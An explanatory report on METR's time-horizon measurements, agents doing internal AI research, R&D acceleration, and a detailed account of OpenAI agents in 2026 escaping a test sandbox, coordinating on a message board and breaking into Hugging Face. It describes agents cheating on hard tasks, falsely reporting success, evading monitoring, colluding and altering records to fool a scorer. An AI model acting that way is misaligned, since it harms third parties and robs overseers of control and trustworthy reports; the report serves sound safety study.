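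Naam also responds to an objection about impossible tasks. METR checks that its tasks are well specified, whereas an employee may ask an agent for something impossible. If 15% of the tasks in the example above were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to four. But the share of impossible tasks would have to be almost exactly 20% to shorten the horizon 133-fold. Impossible tasks could therefore account for some of Naam's gap, but probably not all of it.

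It is unclear which measurement matters more for loss of control. The results on real work probably matter more to an employer who wants an agent to run a project unaided. But some dangerous activities resemble METR's tasks. For example, an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, so a model can learn from practice as it does with coding.

### How reliable the figures are

METR treats the time a person needs for each task as if it were known exactly, but few people attempt each one. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or longer, METR timed people on only five and used estimates for the other 26. In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed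 attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

The doubling time is more reliable because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also double, and the growth rate would stay the same. A 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about five months, assuming a doubling time of 4.3 months.

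An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler, who didn't have the data to check, suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. METR's switch to a new set in January shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments did.

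A second criticism is that METR's formula assumes each doubling in the time a task takes a person adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let difficulty rise at different rates over different ranges of task length, and found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

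To test whether their curve was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian left out groups of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the omitted tasks. Their curve was more accurate than a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures. The estimates changed most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. The estimates for the strongest models hardly changed, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

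Their result does make it riskier to extend the trend to longer tasks. If difficulty levels off over one range, it might also level off, or rise sharply, beyond the lengths METR has tested. An agent that can do a week's work might need little improvement to do a month's, or it might need a great deal. Outside software, the time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

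An agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has got better at hard tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January. This happens because METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so results on the longest tasks affect the whole curve. Suppose the agent in the example above improves from 23 to 44 successes on the four-hour tasks and from 6 to 35 on the 17-hour tasks, with no change on the shorter ones. Its 50% horizon rises from 64 minutes to about two hours and 45 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls from 16 minutes to 13.

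Choices like this matter more when a model can do almost all the tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Forecasts are even more sensitive to modelling choices. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four statistical models that matched METR's past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

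### Other measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A model gets more credit for doing well on benchmarks on which other strong models do poorly, and models can be compared even if they didn't all take the same ones. The index draws on much more than METR's 228 tasks, but its scores don't correspond to any particular amount of work, and a score of 160 isn't twice as good as one of 80.

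According to Hong, the two models at the top of the index are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which both fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. A top score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do real work well. Because the index doesn't rely on human completion times, errors in those times can't distort it. But the index can't confirm METR's doubling time, because its points don't convert to hours at a fixed rate.

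The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs its own tests on leading models, has also found that the length of software and cybersecurity tasks that models can complete unaided is growing rapidly. In simplified settings, models have become better at some of the skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers. These skills bear more directly on loss of control than most of METR's tasks, but simplified settings lack many of the defences a model would meet on the open internet.

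### Longer tasks and human checks

People usually check an agent's work when it finishes a task, so longer tasks mean fewer checks for the same amount of work. Suppose an agent does work that would take a person 40 hours. Someone checks each finished task and always spots any mistake, and a mistake is equally likely at any point:

| Length of each task | Checks in 40 hours of work | Average work done between a mistake and the next check |
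|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 30 minutes |
| 8 hours | 5 | 4 hours |
| 40 hours | 1 | 20 hours |

An agent doing a task that would take a person 40 hours works without a check until the end, so it can build on an early mistake for days' worth of work. It may take as many steps and make as many mistakes in forty one-hour tasks, but people can check its work after each one. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish the 40-hour task in eight hours, perhaps overnight.

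Longer tasks are also harder to check. METR gives the example of fixing a complicated system where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A manager who checks halfway through would have to work out what had been tried before noticing that something was wrong.

Longer horizons also give people more reason to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. If a one-hour task takes 20 minutes to explain and check, delegating it saves 30 minutes of work on average, for a net gain of ten minutes. If a 40-hour task takes two hours to explain and check, delegating it saves 20 hours on average, for a net gain of 18. Delegating the longer task is clearly worthwhile despite the 50% failure rate, provided that failures are easy to spot and do no damage. Falling AI prices strengthen this incentive.

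The length of task that one agent can complete may eventually stop limiting how much work AI can do without a human check. Cotra points out that people usually divide a year-long project into pieces that take days or weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and keep making progress on a project of any size. She doubts that this will work completely, because people on large projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that written records don't capture. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. An AI manager would then do many of the checks that a human colleague does now.

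### Longer horizons and danger

An agent with a longer horizon fails less often on tasks of a given length. If the agent in the example doubled its 50% horizon twice, from 64 minutes to 256, its success rate on 64-minute tasks would rise from 50% to 80%. A longer horizon doesn't by itself make an agent more dangerous, but the risk is more likely to rise if the owner responds by giving it longer tasks and checking less often.

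The time horizon also doesn't measure what an agent is inclined to do or what it has access to. The coding agent that wiped a company's database in 2025 did so when the longest horizons were only a few hours. An agent that can do a week's work inside a sealed test environment may have much less opportunity to cause harm.

METR looks at more than the horizon when it judges risk. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, longer than its predecessor's. But it still judged the model a low-risk step in terms of automating AI research or spreading out of human control, partly because the model's affordances, design and training incentives hadn't changed in ways that would affect the risk.

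METR made that judgement when horizons were a few hours long, and it wouldn't necessarily apply to an agent that can do a week's work. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan is fairly safe in that respect, whatever its goals. As horizons lengthen, developers can rely less on this inability and have to rely more on the model's inclinations, the access they give it and how closely they watch it.

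## AI agents doing AI research inside the companies

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before public release. These systems now do part of the work of building their successors. Companies have an unusually strong incentive to delegate this work, because much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, which current agents do well, and because a company that finishes a better model early gains an advantage over its rivals.

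Outsiders see little of this research. Customers may notice if a public chatbot misbehaves, but only employees can notice when an unreleased model does. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026), transparency laws in California, New York and the EU mostly concern models that companies sell to the public. A company could therefore rely heavily on a much stronger unreleased model and tell the public little about it.

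### METR's study of four companies

The most detailed outside account of internal deployment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then published one report on all four, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026.

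Safety tests usually examine a single model around the time of its release. They leave out how the company has set up its computers, accounts and monitoring, which can matter as much as the model. METR instead assessed the companies, using an exercise designed to be repeated periodically.

METR mainly asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

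Agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They did best on tasks where people or software could easily check progress, such as rewriting an existing program, looking for security flaws or making code run faster. They completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks.

The agents have wide permissions, mostly because this is convenient. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent working for an employee can usually use the employee's ordinary tools, including those for starting jobs on the company's cloud computers. Most people who use agents at technology companies also let them act without asking for approval at each step. As a result, some agents can do much the same things as a research scientist. An agent can get this access through the scientist's account without anyone having decided that an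 AI system should have it.

The most important exception was access to the models' weights, which two people had to approve at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's evidence on motive comes mainly from what agents did when a task was too hard for them. METR collected incidents from public reports, private company reports and its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped and how much it had done to hide it. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. On one programming task that METR had made especially difficult, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates because most of their tests are easier.

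An agent might try to get more computing power for the same reason. 80,000 Hours describes a task that required Claude Opus 4.6 to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scoring covered only its output, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. Agents often work under limits on computing power, so one that has learnt to finish tasks by almost any means has a reason to take more than its share.

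An agent can have this motive without wanting to escape or gain power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so the doubts that Uuk and colleagues raised about constructed tests apply less to its finding.

Agents also had the means to obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they were working for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. 80,000 Hours estimates that such an operation would probably be small, running around one copy of a leading model.

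Keeping a rogue deployment going would be much harder, because one mistake could give it away. Suppose that staying hidden for several weeks takes 50 independent steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting them all right. At 99%, the chance is about 60%. This helps explain why METR found in March that agents were bad at sustaining rogue deployments but still expected them to become substantially better within months.

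The agents' judgement was especially poor. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model and wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell which were which. In a separate test of judgement, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made none in any of four runs.

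As for opportunity, monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied and it had weaknesses that a more capable agent might exploit. Overseers could also read the models' reasoning, because the models still had to write it out to solve hard problems. The researcher inside Anthropic estimated that the company would catch a hostile model within days, or at most weeks, and could then undo most of what it had done.

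METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running while the company made a serious effort to shut it down. This conclusion means that a small rogue deployment could have happened, but includes no estimate of how likely one was. 80,000 Hours makes a stronger claim by omitting "plausibly" and telling listeners that the models have the means, motive, and opportunity.

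Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, a rogue deployment isn't a loss of control if the company can find it and shut it down without great difficulty. But in March 2026 companies were protected largely by the agents' bad judgement, and they are trying hard to improve that judgement because bad judgement also makes the agents less useful.

### How much the companies could leave out

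Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether other companies joined and left. The results might be better than those of a typical AI company, because a company with embarrassing results could easily have withdrawn.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. But the agreements did not let the companies approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

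The findings are also old for this field. The companies have since built several stronger models, and in July OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

### When AI research speeds itself up

If AI makes research faster, better models arrive sooner, and companies can then give those models more of the research to do. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than the research gets harder.

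Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Each new generation also multiplies the speed of research by some factor. The time each generation takes is then the previous time multiplied by 1.5 and divided by that factor:

| Research speed is multiplied by | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
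|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 23 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

With a factor of 1.2, every generation after the first arrives sooner than it would without AI, but progress still slows down. Evidence that AI helps researchers is therefore not enough to show that progress will accelerate. With a factor of two, each generation takes three quarters as long as the last. If that pattern continued, there would be infinitely many generations within 48 months, but something the example leaves out, such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes, would slow progress first.

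Researchers need computing power to train models and test ideas, so becoming more productive doesn't speed up AI research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa of METR (July 2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for AI research as a whole to go twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten months, with seven for the researchers' own work and three for waiting while computers train models. If the researchers worked 3.5 times as fast, their part would take two months and the whole project five, half the original time. Even infinitely fast researchers would need three months, unless the company bought more computers or found a way to train models with less computing power, which AI could help with.

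It is hard to tell how productive the researchers have become. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and some of the extra code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, because nobody would have bothered to write it by hand. The quality of agents' code is also in doubt. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed automated tests.

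A report that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive also met with scepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claim to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could work four hours for every hour they work now, in meetings as well as in coding, and calls the claim in that sense "very unlikely" to be true.

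### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

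METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. It is therefore unclear how far the result applies to more complex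 work.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain about them.

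METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems keep building better versions of themselves, less than a year away. That is a lot to infer from one change of pace, though the result surprised some experts, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

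The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested a less dramatic explanation, in which Anthropic's large Mythos model produced a one-time jump and progress then continued at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this combination fits the scores quite well. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A jump of four or five points, plus a year of growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, would produce about the same gain. Under this explanation, the following year's gain would be smaller, because the faster growth would continue but the jump would not recur.

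Capabilities can also accelerate because people invent a better way to train models. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures and found one on three of them, beginning around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not been training models to work under those conditions. A rise in test scores may therefore partly reflect a change in what companies train models to do.

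Anthropic's public risk report in August gave a less complete picture than the private version of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

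METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample.

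### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. If a model always gives a probability of one half to the piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is two, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 0.69, is called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

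Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. He explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that releasing them helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but that he considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify doing so.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Until February 2026 loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. The acceleration is surprising because standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

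AI need not have caused the acceleration. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years' worth of human research at once, and quickly trained larger models on computers it already had. Loss would fall more slowly once it had used up that backlog of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have considered it as the default explanation. The objection is reasonable because the rapid fall in loss has lasted less than a year and comes from a single company.

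Pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capabilities. A company could make much better models without any change in pretraining loss, and if that loss falls seven times as fast, it doesn't mean that the finished models are improving seven times as fast.

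Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing limits on AI development on it. OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but much weaker evidence of how much AI contributed to that improvement.

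### What agents still do badly

Agents do much worse at work that needs judgement. METR found them significantly weaker at tasks that required strategy, stealth or anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes also forced the shop to close for three days.

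This is only indirect evidence, because running a shop isn't AI research. METR ran a trial closer to AI research, in which models designed AI tests. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, though they saw clear improvement over the year.

These weaknesses don't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster, because agents that can only do the engineering can still let researchers try more ideas.

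But the need for human judgement would limit the acceleration. Suppose the researchers in the ten-month project spend one of their seven months choosing what to try and judging the results, and AI does the other six months' work instantly. The project would still take four months, one for those decisions and three for training, and better engineering agents couldn't shorten it further. Progress could speed up again only if AI also learnt to make those decisions or if training took less time.

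Some people inside the companies expect AI to take over AI development soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that at least one AI company will hand AI development over to its own model by the end of 2028. The agents' poor judgement in early 2026 doesn't rule this out. But 80,000 Hours notes that nobody yet knows whether larger models trained in the current way will have better judgement, or whether that will take methods not yet invented.

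Unreliable reporting could cause trouble even if the agents' judgement improves. In one test that 80,000 Hours cites, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts at an impossible programming task, up from 7% for the previous model. As agents do more of the work, managers will depend more on the agents' summaries to decide what has succeeded. A manager who believed a false report might plan the next experiment around a result that doesn't exist.

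### When the research is about safety

AI companies also want AI to help with research on making AI safe. If AI sped up this research as much as it sped up work on making models more capable, safety methods would have some chance of keeping pace. But safety research may speed up less, because its results are often harder to check.

Software can immediately measure whether a change makes a program run faster, and METR found that agents do best at this kind of work. It is much harder to tell whether a new training method has made a model honest or only better at seeming honest.

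Tasks that are harder to check also give models more chances to deceive their evaluators, as 80,000 Hours points out. Training reinforces this deception each time it succeeds.

If agents completed 20% of tasks in capabilities research but only 10% in safety research, a safety team would need twice as many attempts as a capabilities team to complete the same number. That would be expensive but manageable if the team knew about the gap. The greater danger is that the team would draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. For example, if an agent testing a new way of detecting deception abandons a version that works without telling the team, the team may decide that the method is useless and drop it. A larger budget wouldn't prevent that mistake.

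A company could have a second model check the agent's work, but that model would usually be the company's own. 80,000 Hours explains that staff can test such a monitor by showing it invented examples of bad behaviour. If the monitor doesn't flag them, staff know there is a problem. Companies do little of this testing because most don't yet expect their models to collude. The test would become less informative if models learnt to recognise the invented examples. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found that recent models can increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because something about the test looks fake.

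This complicates plans to slow AI development until safety methods catch up. Pachocki has proposed that companies set limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. If AI agents do much of the work of developing and testing its safety methods, the company will need a way to check that work without relying on the same agents.

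## The OpenAI and Anthropic agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test while cut off from the internet and from each other. No person directed the attack, and OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after it ended. In the spring METR had judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but this attack was larger than that.

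Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is by three researchers whom OpenAI had invited to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on how the agents reasoned and worked together.

### The first messages

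The agents first messaged each other in May, when OpenAI was still training some of the models involved. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to get online through a shared internal service that agents use to download software. It failed, but left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing file about proteins, reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it. It left a note on the shared service saying "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

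Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents then used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI discovered only after the failure that the agents had taken over the service.

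OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

### The attack

The new round of tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and others on an internal research model OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. Early on 8 July, less than two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online, agents reached the internet again.

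That evening an agent with an impossible task started what became the main message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data. Another agent did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds more stopped what they were doing to join in. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly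 joined the attack.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, collected passwords and keys, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They changed one of those collections, but the change never reached the software that Hugging Face runs for its users. They also misused an account at a second company and a program run by a customer of a third.

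The attack then faded. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the agents on the board had found little of use for the test. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs stopped at once. OpenAI did not deliberately end the attack, because it did not yet know about it.

### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

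On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had broken out of their test environment and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research computers. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had used keys that agents in the earlier attack had left behind. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in to its own systems. The following day, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

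Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. On 20 July OpenAI halted ExploitGym, deleted 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July its staff believed they had shut down every version of the research model, but they later found another still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

### What the agents were trying to do

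In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

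OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find the solutions online. The agents' early searches fit that description, but it doesn't explain why they continued after they could produce every flag. Continuing would make sense if they were trying to satisfy a check they couldn't see, because they would have had no way to tell when they had done enough.

The agents were also well organised. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, saying that the research would be useful to the group and that they wanted to help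 their peers.

At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in altering their records, and about 7% of the records contained small alterations. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, never people. OpenAI similarly found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are reassuring about what the agents wanted, but an agent that can alter a record to fool a scorer may also mislead a person who reads it later.

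### What the investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of individual runs. Reading them all in that time would have meant about 72 extremely long records per person per day, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable, but less so the figures that depend on interpretation, such as the estimate that 60% of the board's traffic on the afternoon of 11 July concerned the attack. A small share of the agents' communication was also missing from the data.

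OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. The company is therefore the only detailed source on the messages in May and the break-in to its own computers on 19 July. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

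Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits.

### Capability, incentive or error

The impossible tasks were an error. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might have no solution, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Better checking would have removed some of them. But it can be hard to tell whether a weakness in a program can be exploited, and OpenAI concedes that it can't ensure that all its training problems work as intended. Customers will also ask agents for things that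 can't be done.

An agent that gave up easily would have done little harm when given an impossible task. OpenAI deliberately made its models persistent because persistence makes an agent useful for long and difficult work, so the persistence came from a commercial incentive. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason, and in this test it let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can.

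Training had also rewarded the wrong kind of persistence. In one exercise an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI found that agents tried to probe and exploit their surroundings more often over the course of one of the training runs behind the research model. That model was being trained while the first message board was in use, so it may have learnt from experience that such boards were helpful, though nobody at OpenAI intended to teach it this.

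The number of agents mattered because only one had to start the board. If one agent in 10,000 would do so, the chance that at least one of 30,000 does is about 95%. The others only have to come across the result, so treating failures as independent understates the risk once agents can communicate. OpenAI had an incentive to run so many agents because more runs give a better measurement, and computing was cheap enough for it to do so.

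Giving all the agents access to one service through one shared login was convenient, because agents need to install software to do their work, but it was a security mistake. The agents' capability mattered just as much. They got past OpenAI's restrictions by finding flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the service knew about, and when OpenAI fixed the first set, they found more. Weaker agents would probably have stayed inside the same badly designed system.

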